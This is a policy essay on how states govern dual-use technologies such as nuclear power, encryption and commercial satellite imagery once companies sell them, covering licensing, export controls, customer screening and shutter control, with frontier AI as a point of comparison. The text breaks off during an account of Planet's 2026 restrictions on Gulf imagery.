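# Governing dangerous capabilities once they shift from state labs to commercial markets

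## What changes when a state loses its monopoly on a technology

A state has a monopoly on a technology when only its government and the government's contractors can hold it, either because the law forbids everyone else or because nobody else has the means. Nuclear power, strong encryption and detailed satellite imagery all began as state monopolies or close to it. Only a few intelligence services once had the tools for breaking into phones and computers, and governments dominated the early market for very powerful computers. Companies now sell all of these. Commercial supply means that a company sells a capability, or access to it, to buyers other than its own government.

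Each of these technologies is dual-use, meaning it has both civil applications and military or criminal ones. A government that releases such a technology generally wants the civil use to spread without the dangerous use spreading too. It tries to achieve this through regulatory controls, which are weaker than ownership was.

### What an owner can do

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear technology under almost complete government control. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian agency, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country (plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else capable of a powerful chain reaction). The Commission also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It could distribute modest quantities to researchers and doctors, but never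 enough for a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undeclared purpose. It could not supply any to foreign governments.

The government controlled knowledge as well as owning the material. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. This information was therefore secret by default. A person who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it. Congress also revoked, with compensation, existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and ordered inventors to report new inventions of this kind to the Commission.

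A state that owns a technology also chooses who works on it. No contractor could let an employee see restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American atomic secrecy, traces these methods to the wartime scientists who ran military research from 1940 and gave each person only the information needed for his task. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, then applied rigorous secrecy to many employees of private companies and universities, which the United States had not done before.

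All of these powers apply only to what the owner holds. Some American policymakers expected their monopoly on nuclear weapons to last indefinitely, as Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A state can't take back a secret once it has leaked, and a determined rival can repeat the research itself.

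### How a technology leaves state hands

A government may release a technology deliberately, by law. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1954 and for satellite imagery with the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, which provided for licences for private operators. A government may do this even if it isn't confident that the danger has passed. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the 1954 decision mostly to the fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civil nuclear power; few officials thought the country urgently needed the electricity. Release by law gives the regulator a large advantage because the government can set conditions before the first company opens for business.

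When outsiders invent a technology independently, the state has no property to withhold or sale to refuse. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford University, published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and eavesdropping service, accepted that they had seen no classified material but still "regarded the technique as classified", according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes. Its director sought a law modeled on the atomic energy legislation, failed, and settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers submitted papers for review before publication. The scheme lasted about a decade.

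The third route is through people who learn a craft in government service and then move to private firms, bringing their skills even if they take no documents. Veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, helped develop NSO Group's phone-hacking technology, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's *Where NSO Group Came From* (2021). The Intercept's *How Israel Became a Hub for Surveillance Technology* (2016) describes another Israeli surveillance company, the Mer Group, whose chief executive had spent 22 years in the same unit. The state keeps its own capability and can still regulate these firms, but it now has a domestic industry with an interest in exporting.

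The routes can overlap when a state deliberately releases a technology in response to its availability elsewhere. Congress, for example, moved towards private satellite imagery partly because a French satellite, SPOT, had succeeded commercially.

States never held a monopoly on synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer specifies. It is therefore only a partial case, but it belongs in the comparison because it is the fullest trial so far of private suppliers checking their own customers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, was never a state monopoly either. Kim (2026) stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* that private firms built it with private capital, and cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024.

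### What a government can do once companies sell

A state with a monopoly on a technology can keep it from a buyer by declining to sell. Once a commercial market exists, the state has to influence other people's sales, which it can do in roughly five ways: licensing, export restrictions, requirements that suppliers screen their customers, government purchases, and penalties.

A *licence* is official permission for an activity, sale or export that would otherwise be unlawful. Much of its force comes from the conditions attached and the threat of withdrawal. Licences under the 1946 Act already had the standard features, although Congress allowed hardly any commercial activity to which they could apply. Each licence ran for a fixed period, the Commission could revoke it at any time, and an applicant had to be equipped to meet safety standards and willing to share technical data.

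An *export control* is a rule that requires a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or persons. A *deemed export* takes place when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. American law treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, notes that no equipment or material has to leave the United States. An engineer may need a licence just to show controlled source code to a visiting foreign colleague. In *What is a deemed export?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers these rules, lists the main exemptions. Permanent residents and certain protected persons do not count as foreign for this purpose, and research whose results scientists ordinarily publish needs no licence.

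A well-known weakness of export controls is *foreign availability*, the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent product from suppliers outside the controlling state's reach. BIS rules recognize this weakness, and a formal finding of foreign availability requires that the foreign product be of comparable quality, come from a non-American source, be actually available to the country in question, and exist in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines an item as available to a country if the country produces it or can obtain it from a third country.

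Foreign availability is partly a result of export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that one country's controls can work alone when the item gives a military or intelligence advantage that is not widely available (CNAS, 2020). In other cases, the controls encourage investment in production abroad, so the target still gets the item and the country imposing them loses industry. American satellite policy took account of this as early as 1994, when a presidential directive set a presumption in favour of licensing any system whose performance was already available, or planned, on the world market (summarised in the White House's *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*).

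Regulators are in a much better position when a technology has a *chokepoint*, a scarce input or stage of supply that few firms control and officials can watch. Nuclear weapons need fissionable material, which is hard to make and possible to count, whereas encryption consists largely of algorithms and software that anyone can copy. Vermeer treats this difference between physical and nonphysical assets as one of the main reasons nuclear controls achieved more than encryption controls.

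In *customer screening*, also called know-your-customer, a supplier checks who a buyer is and what the buyer wants the product for. Some suppliers do this voluntarily, and others do it because the law effectively requires it. *Introduction to Export Control*, a compliance guide, says that companies compare buyers with sanctions lists, make know-your-customer checks and keep systems to prevent unauthorised shipments, including shipments of software. Screening shifts the job of refusing buyers from public officials to firms that earn money from sales. Export controls in general "depend on industry for their effectiveness", according to CNAS, since companies must know the rules and keep paying for training and audits.

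A government can also control a product by buying it. During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the United States bought exclusive rights to one company's satellite images of the area of operations. It already had shutter control, the legal power to order a licensed operator to stop taking or releasing images, but the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002) explains that using this power was likely to lead to a court case, a risk the contract avoided. All the other methods depend on the threat of punishment. Fines and prison deter suppliers the state can take to court, but have very little effect on a manufacturer in another country.

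### Three tests of survival

Whether a control has survived the move to the market depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Is the rule still in force?
2. Do suppliers obey it?
3. Does it still deny the capability to the people or states it targets?

Companies can comply fully with an export control that no longer keeps the technology from its target. Suppose country A makes the best thermal cameras in the world and in 2010 forbids their sale to country B without a licence. In 2014 a firm in country C, which has no such law, starts selling a camera almost as good, and by 2020 B's army owns five thousand of them. A's law is still in force, and its officials can truthfully report full compliance every year, because all three of A's manufacturers turn down every order from B and auditors find no smuggling.

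Legal scholars distinguish between compliance and effectiveness, as Raustiala (2000) discusses in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. American export law draws a similar distinction. Under the BIS definition, a control aimed at a hostile country is "ineffective" when keeping it would not restrict that country's access to items of significant military value, which can be true even if every exporter complies.

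The questions also require different evidence. The statute book shows whether a rule is in force. Audits, prosecutions and leaked customer lists give some idea of whether people obey it. Judging whether it keeps the technology from its targets requires knowing what they possess, which they have good reason to hide. Denial is also a matter of degree. Vermeer concludes that American export rules very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, probably the ones who worried the security agencies most, obtained it anyway. A control that only delays its targets or raises the price still has some effect, and whether that is enough depends on what the government needed the time for.

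### What a few cases can and cannot show

The historical evidence is a handful of mostly American cases. They can show how a control worked or failed, and one clear failure refutes the claim that a given type of control always works, but they are not enough to estimate a success rate.

Researchers also did not choose their cases at random. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance for AI, and found none of them a perfect analogue. Other comparisons cover about as few cases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), for example, examines five international security agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes several studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test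 in 1945, when there was no commercial market in nuclear power to govern.

The American bias affects the results in at least two ways. A U.S. rule covers more of a market when American firms lead it, and foreign suppliers would undercut the same rule sooner in a smaller country. The United States also has unusually strong constitutional protection for speech, which made it doubtful that the government could stop researchers from publishing on cryptography. A state without that protection might have kept control of the technology for longer.

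Even within a single case, it is hard to tell which causes produced the outcome. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, later recalled that foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the agency had feared. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, he explained this by saying that hardly anyone outside governments wanted the product. If he is right, some of what looks like successful denial was lack of demand. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons although dozens could have, but treaties, inspections, limits on suppliers and the difficulty of the work all operated at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

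Cases that left public documents are over-represented, and the documents can be misleading. In 1979 Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher widely used by banks and businesses. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, papers declassified decades later show that the agency had pressed IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, making it easier to break, and that the two had compromised on 56. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, had to request the NSA's own history of its Cold War work and received it with major redactions. The record on hacking tools is even thinner. OCCRP notes that nobody outside government knows how far states really restrict the sales.

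It is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. A quiet refusal to sell leaves less of a record than a scandal, which would make controls look less effective than they were. But a target that got what it wanted has no reason to announce it, which would make them look more effective. Findings about whether controls kept a technology from their targets therefore deserve less confidence than findings about whether a rule is in force.

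## Licensing plants and materials in civil nuclear power

The US Congress ended the government's monopoly on civil nuclear power by letting companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. It replaced government ownership with a licensing system that is still in use, although the government is now rewriting much of it.

### From ownership to licences

Even apart from its secrecy rules, the 1946 Act made a private nuclear power station practically impossible. It allowed licences to use atomic energy, but with a few exceptions these could not cover activities that also produced fissionable material. Reactors that run on uranium produce plutonium, so this excluded nearly every design. Before licensing any new civil use, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also had to report on its likely effects and wait ninety days after the U.S. Congress received the report.

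The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act. It ended the government's monopoly on technical data and directed the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private industry, as Walker (2000) recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*. Companies could now own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them.

Congress ended that arrangement too with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964. From 1969 the AEC could enrich uranium for private customers under long-term contracts, and after a transition period, companies had to own their reactor fuel from mid-1973. However, under section 20 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act reduces the government's authority to regulate nuclear materials and plants or to control their export. A utility could buy and sell fuel only if both parties had permission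 to hold it.

### How the controls work

A company needs permission to build a reactor and permission to run it. Under the original procedure, Walker explains, a company submitted a safety analysis and received a construction permit if the AEC found the analysis acceptable. Once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, the company received a licence to load fuel and start operating. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed each application before the commissioners decided. For a construction permit, the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk to the public, not a finished design. Construction could therefore begin while safety questions were still open, which officials knew was debatable. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a single combined licence.

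The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote the industry it licensed. *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the AEC's aim as protecting the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely, and the AEC granted the permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without injuring anyone. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to a separate body, the NRC.

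Holding nuclear material also requires permission. The law distinguishes source material (uranium and thorium), special nuclear material (originally called fissionable material) and byproduct material, which includes the radioactive isotopes that reactors create. The wording of these definitions has changed only slightly since 1946, according to the National Academies' *The McMahon Act*.

Licensees that hold significant amounts of special nuclear material must account for it. They record what comes in and goes out, measure what they have at set intervals, and compare the result with their books:

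inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts) − (closing stock + shipments)

If a fuel plant opens the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 10,000 kg and ships 9,500 kg, it should have 2,500 kg left. If the staff measure only 2,494 kg, the inventory difference is 6 kg. Someone may have stolen the missing uranium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the plant may never have received it, since a 0.1 percent error in measuring the receipts would amount to 10 kg. Accounting therefore reveals a large theft much more reliably than a small one. In 1965 the AEC found that NUMEC, a Pennsylvania company that processed highly enriched uranium, could not account for roughly 200 pounds of it. Investigators never settled whether someone had taken it or the plant had lost it as waste.

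Inspectors check material accounts and the plants themselves. The NRC has stationed inspectors full-time at reactor sites since the late 1970s, and it tests security with mock attacks. INPO, the operators' peer-review body, makes separate visits. The NRC took 71 enforcement actions of the more serious kind in 2025, against 73 the year before, according to *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis's nuclear law blog.

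A company that wants to export nuclear material or reactor equipment needs a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under Part 110 of the federal nuclear regulations. Less sensitive items may qualify for a *general licence*, which anyone may use without applying. The eCFR's *General license for the export of nuclear reactor components* covers certain parts bound for listed countries. Exports of reactors and fuel also require an agreement in which the receiving country promises not to use them for explosives and accepts international inspection.

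Congress tightened the terms of these agreements in 1978 in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device. The device's plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but international inspectors had no right to check.

The Department of Energy controls the export of know-how separately, under a rule called Part 810. The 1946 Act forbade Americans to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing fissionable material abroad, and the 1954 Act replaced this ban with a requirement for authorization. An engineer who advises a foreign reactor project may need approval even if no equipment crosses a border. The rule also covers deemed exports, in which controlled technology is shared with foreign nationals inside the United States.

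Part 810 has two forms of approval. A general authorization usually requires only a report to the Department of Energy, while a specific authorization requires an application in advance, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Energy issues final rule*. The rule once authorized exports generally and listed the exceptions. Since 2015 the department has instead listed the approved destinations, so exports to a country it has not considered need a specific authorization. *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (Department of Energy, 2025) added the Philippines and Singapore to the list, and the addition of Thailand brought the total to 51 (Department of Energy, 2026). Small businesses told the department that their first application had taken up to 40 hours of legal help.

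### What the companies got in return

In the 1950s few utilities were eager to build reactors. Coal and oil plants were cheaper. Walker also quotes a General Electric manager who told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful the industry was. The AEC offered to do research in its own laboratories, pay for some of the companies' research and waive its fuel-use charges for seven years. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants.

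None of this covered the cost of a catastrophe, which could exceed both a utility's assets and any insurance it could buy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million per reactor, and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. Nobody could claim more than that total from the operator or its suppliers. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

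Congress later shifted most of the cost to the industry. Under amendments passed in 1975, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor operators contribute. The total available is now about $16 billion, and in 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy that weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, since the operator doesn't bear the full cost of the worst ones. Supporters reply that victims would get little from a bankrupt utility, and that the shared payments give each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants.

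Price-Anderson also made the licence more valuable. A licensed company got protection it couldn't buy anywhere else, and in return accepted inspections and insurance requirements. The government could make this bargain because the industry needed its help to exist. A regulator has less to offer companies that are already profitable without government help.

### Secret from birth

Congress kept the category of restricted data in 1954, although it opened much of the information on power reactors to companies. The category covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home, without access to any government document, has created restricted data.

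The government tested this rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had written an article about how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and in March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction. He considered the possible harm from nuclear proliferation serious enough to justify a restraint on the press that American courts almost never allow.

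In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had researched the subject himself. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so it remains law. The rule delayed this article by about six months. It is more effective against people with security clearances, who have agreed to keep secrets and can lose their jobs.

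### Leaks and failed checks

The most damaging known leak from a civil nuclear business took place outside American jurisdiction. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. His job gave him access to secret centrifuge designs, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with what he had learned and helped build its enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served the summons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

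Material accounting couldn't have caught Khan taking knowledge from Urenco, since none of the company's uranium was missing. But Pakistan also had to buy specialized parts and equipment, many of them from European companies, which gave governments a second opportunity to intervene. They often missed it because their export rules did not cover the items or because officials did not enforce the rules.

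American controls on radioactive sources have failed more than once. These are materials that hospitals and industry use for purposes such as treating cancer and sterilizing instruments. They cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but a criminal could use them to spread contamination. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has repeatedly tested the licensing system undercover:

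- GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) judged the NRC's attempts to strengthen licensing ineffective.
- In 2016, GAO's *Nuclear Security* found that the controls had worked in two of three tests.
- In the test behind GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators succeeded in buying material from two American vendors.

According to GAO's later report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, by 2024 the NRC still had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. The commissioners had voted against going ahead with a draft rule that would have addressed some of these recommendations. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to verify more licences. GAO's tests measure whether the checks stop a determined impostor, which an ordinary audit of honest licensees cannot show.

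### Selling the enrichment business

Enrichment stayed in government hands much longer than reactors did. In 1992 Congress moved the business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and in 1998 the government sold it to private investors for about $1.9 billion. The U.S. Code includes limits on who could own the company. *42 USC 2061* still makes government ownership of production plants the general rule, but newer exceptions for licensed plants and USEC's plants leave little of the monopoly.

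The sale created a conflict of interest because USEC was also the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, which competed with its own production. Critics, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, warned that a private company would have a commercial reason to buy less of the Russian uranium. The programme still reached its planned total in 2013, but USEC stopped enriching uranium that year and filed for bankruptcy the next. Urenco then owned the only commercial enrichment plant left in the country.

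NRC licensing applied to the new owners as it would have to any others. The government had lost its dominance as a supplier well before the sale. In the 1960s it enriched nearly all the reactor fuel sold outside the communist countries and could set its own conditions on sales. Once buyers could turn to European and Russian plants, those conditions depended much more on agreement among supplier governments.

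### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. In March 2026, officials expected to meet the November deadline (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). By September, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, put the final rules on plant security and materials licensing in January and February 2027.

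The changes made so far are mostly meant to speed up licensing. The NRC aims to decide on new reactors within 18 months, whereas approvals used to take several years. It has also shortened the hearings in which opponents contest an application. Most should now finish in about a year, and the standards for a licence are unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Another rule lets applicants use an earlier Energy or War Department authorization as evidence that their design is safe, but they must still explain any changes to the design or site. Since July 2026, companies from most wealthy democracies and India have been exempt from the restriction on foreign ownership of reactors.

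Other changes reduce outside scrutiny. The advisory committee that objected to the Lake Erie reactor in 1956 will concentrate on new designs and major safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Morgan Lewis reports that the commissioners approved cutting resources for routine safety inspections by about 38 percent and those for security inspections by 50 percent. The NRC (2026) has also proposed removing what it considers outdated background-check and reporting requirements for the more dangerous radioactive materials, even though the auditors had spent years asking for tighter controls on others.

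The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejects this and told Murphy that the NRC would not approve an unsafe plant to meet a deadline. It is too early to tell from accident or theft records who is right. The inspection cuts do more immediate harm, since inspections are the main way to find out whether licensees obey the rules.

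### How much the material explains

Nuclear licensing easily passes the first test, survival, because the central requirements of 1954 are still law. Reactor operators generally comply, and the enforcement record contains violations but no sign that companies are evading the system as a whole. The third test is whether the controls keep the capability from those they are meant to stop, and the results differ greatly between fuel, radioactive sources and knowledge. No country is known to have built a bomb with material taken from a licensed American power reactor. Undercover buyers did obtain radioactive sources, and neither the secrecy rules nor Urenco's security kept knowledge contained, as Hansen's letter and Khan respectively showed.

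Much of this pattern comes from the material. Ordinary power-reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, and used fuel is so radioactive that it is very hard to steal. The country also has fewer than a hundred power reactors to watch. Radioactive sources, by contrast, are small and spread among thousands of users, and information can be copied without removing the original. The Atomic Energy Act covers all three, so differences in the basic law can't explain the whole gap in results.

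Legal design still matters. The plutonium in India's 1974 test was as easy to count as any other plutonium, but the supply agreement gave no inspector the right to count it. Under the 1964 Act, by contrast, fuel passed into private ownership without any obvious loss of control, because Congress kept the licences, accounts and inspections in place. For a scarce physical material, those controls turned out to matter more than ownership. Scholars disagree about how far this lesson extends to AI, whose most valuable products are information.

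## Licensing the operators of imaging satellites

Nuclear licensing worked best on reactor fuel, which officials could count. Satellite photographs are harder to control because buyers can easily copy them. But taking them requires a satellite, which is expensive, needs a rocket launch and follows an orbit that others can track. The United States therefore licenses the companies that operate these satellites. For years it used the licences to control what they could photograph and sell, which worked while American companies had few competitors.

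### From spy satellites to a licensed industry

American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960. Their early cameras had a *resolution* (roughly the size of the smallest object they could show) of about 12 metres. By the late 1960s, the best cameras could show objects less than a metre across. Civilian users had only much coarser pictures from Landsat, a NASA programme that started in 1972 with a resolution of about 80 metres, which is enough to map forests and crops but not to count aircraft at an airfield.

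A 1984 law already allowed private companies to apply for licences, although its main purpose was to hand Landsat over to a private operator. Landsat's prices rose and many researchers stopped buying its images. By 1992, Russia was selling images with a resolution of about 2 metres. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 returned Landsat to the government and made private licences easier to get. Licences also had a basis in the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for authorizing and supervising what its companies do in space.

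The Act left companies unsure how sharp a picture the government would let them sell. President Clinton's directive of March 1994 largely settled this by setting a presumption in favour of licensing systems that matched what was available or planned abroad. Lockheed soon received a licence for a satellite with 1-metre resolution. Space Imaging, a company Lockheed helped to found, launched it in 1999 as Ikonos. Anyone who could pay and whose name passed a check could now buy pictures that only intelligence agencies could take a generation earlier.

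### What a licence contained

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. Under the 1994 policy, an operator had to keep a record of everything it told its satellite to photograph and let the government inspect that record. The operator also had to notify the government before making significant agreements with foreign partners.

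Licences also limited resolution. For years companies could not sell ordinary customers images finer than 0.5 metres, even if their satellites could take them. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, had a resolution of 0.41 metres, and its owner had to blur the images slightly for everyone except the US government and buyers the government approved. In 2014 the Commerce Department relaxed the limit to 0.25 metres. Sanctions law separately barred sales to certain countries and people.

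Shutter control, a temporary order restricting pictures of an area, was the most drastic license condition. The Secretary of Commerce issues the order after the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides that the pictures would harm national security or foreign policy.

Companies had little say in their license conditions under the old system. Officials from several departments negotiated the conditions in private, and an applicant might wait 120 days or more to learn them, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which announced the current system. NOAA nevertheless considered the old system effective at first, because American companies were often the only source of such images.

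One licence condition applies only to images of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids American operators to release images of the country that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources. The limit is meant to follow the market, but it changes only when the Commerce Department announces a new figure. The department set it at 2 metres and left it there for more than twenty years, although European operators were selling much sharper images by about 2012. Archaeologists and human rights researchers complained that they could see Israel and the Palestinian territories in less detail than almost anywhere else. In 2020 the department changed the limit to 0.4 metres.

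### The three tiers of 2020

The delay over Israel was an extreme case of a general problem. There were no private imaging satellites in 1992, but by 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, over forty other countries had imaging satellites, and NOAA estimated that foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 systems since 2006.

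The old licence conditions did the clearest harm in radar imaging. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and build a picture from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. American licences barred radar images finer than 0.5 metres while some foreign companies were selling them at 0.24 metres. NOAA pointed out that relaxing each limit only after foreign companies had passed it would leave American companies "no better than tied for first place". It also thought strict licences had arguably driven some companies to set up abroad, adding to the competition that made the licences ineffective.

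NOAA first proposed to sort satellites by how much risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts them by whether customers can already get equivalent images elsewhere:

| Tier | Who already supplies equivalent images | Must obey shutter control? | Temporary conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | No | No |
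| 2 | Only US licensees | Yes | No |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | Possible, usually for three years at most |

The current text of *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats images as equivalent if one is a market substitute for the other. This depends on their sharpness, the wavelengths they record, how often the satellite passes over and any restrictions a foreign government imposes. Images are available only if someone other than a government can obtain them readily and consistently. The rule therefore counts free images from Europe's Copernicus satellites as available, but not images from a Chinese spy satellite, whatever their quality.

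Operators in every tier must certify once a year that their licence is accurate, admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice, make images of any country's territory available to that country's government on reasonable terms, and respect the Israel limit. Tier 2 and Tier 3 operators must also be ready at all times to carry out a shutter order, including by encrypting their transmissions. They may photograph another satellite in detail only with its owner's consent.

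The Commerce Department must decide on an application within 60 days, and it can refuse only if it has specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules. It also gave up the power to unilaterally add conditions to a licence after issuing it.

Suppose a company in Colorado applies in January 2027 to fly a satellite that takes thermal images. Its camera has a resolution of 2 metres, and nobody else sells thermal images finer than 4 metres, so Commerce puts it in Tier 3. The Defense Department has 21 days to request temporary conditions, and it asks for a one-year ban on night images of American naval bases. The company launches the satellite in 2028, and the ban's one-year term starts that June, when the company delivers its first usable images. In 2029 the department gets a one-year extension by showing that the navy needs more time to change its routines.

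Early in 2030 a second American company starts selling heat images just as sharp. Commerce moves the first satellite to Tier 2 and the ban on images of naval bases ends, but the government can still order both companies to stop photographing an area. In 2031 a Japanese company starts selling an equivalent product, and both American systems move to Tier 1. If a war starts in 2032, neither company has to obey a shutter order. Even if the Japanese company goes bankrupt in 2033, the American systems stay in Tier 1, because Commerce can't move a system to a higher-numbered tier unless its operator asks to change the licence.

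This makes the rule much quicker to relax than to tighten. It also lets a very dangerous capability go almost unregulated if one foreign company sells it. NOAA accepted this because restricting the American product would not prevent the harm. The government would have to protect itself by changing its own operations, and temporary conditions would give it time.

That argument is strongest when the foreign company will sell to anyone. If the company belongs to an ally that would refuse the same customers, a restriction on American companies could still work. The definition of a market substitute lets officials consider such restrictions, but only when deciding whether the products are equivalent. Extra suppliers matter even when their pictures are no sharper, because more satellites can photograph the same place more often.

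In 2023, about three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 of the temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences. Keeping a condition beyond three years would have required a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State. Many of the removed conditions concerned radar. Within weeks, Umbra, a Californian company that had been selling radar images at 0.25-metre resolution, began offering them at 0.16 metres.

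### Buying the pictures instead

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Instead of using shutter control, the Pentagon bought all of the satellite's available capacity over the area, for about $1.9 million in the first month.

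Critics called the purchase from Space Imaging "checkbook shutter control". It kept the pictures away from the Taliban, and also from newspapers and aid agencies, without any official having to justify an order. CJR considers the legal risk of a shutter order smaller than the Congressional Research Service did, since the order would go to a satellite company and not to a publisher. No court has settled the question because the government has never issued such an order.

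Buying up the supply was practical because only one company was selling, and it had one satellite. Planet Labs, a Californian company, now operates more than two hundred. The government would have to pay Planet Labs and its American competitors and persuade foreign companies to sell, and a Chinese company working with the other side would have little reason to agree.

### The blackout of 2026

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran attacked American bases and other targets in the Gulf. Within days, reporters were using commercial satellite images to describe the damage. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details, CNN showed a wrecked operations centre in Kuwait where six American service members had died. Several news organizations reported that the United States had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people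 at an Iranian school, and the Pentagon at first disputed this.

Planet then restricted access in three steps:

- On 6 March it put a 96-hour hold on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Customers normally got them almost immediately, as Agence France-Presse's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) noted. The hold did not yet cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether the government had asked for it, according to TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours* (2026).
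- On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. A spokesperson insisted that no government had required this and that "It is Planet's decision" (The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).
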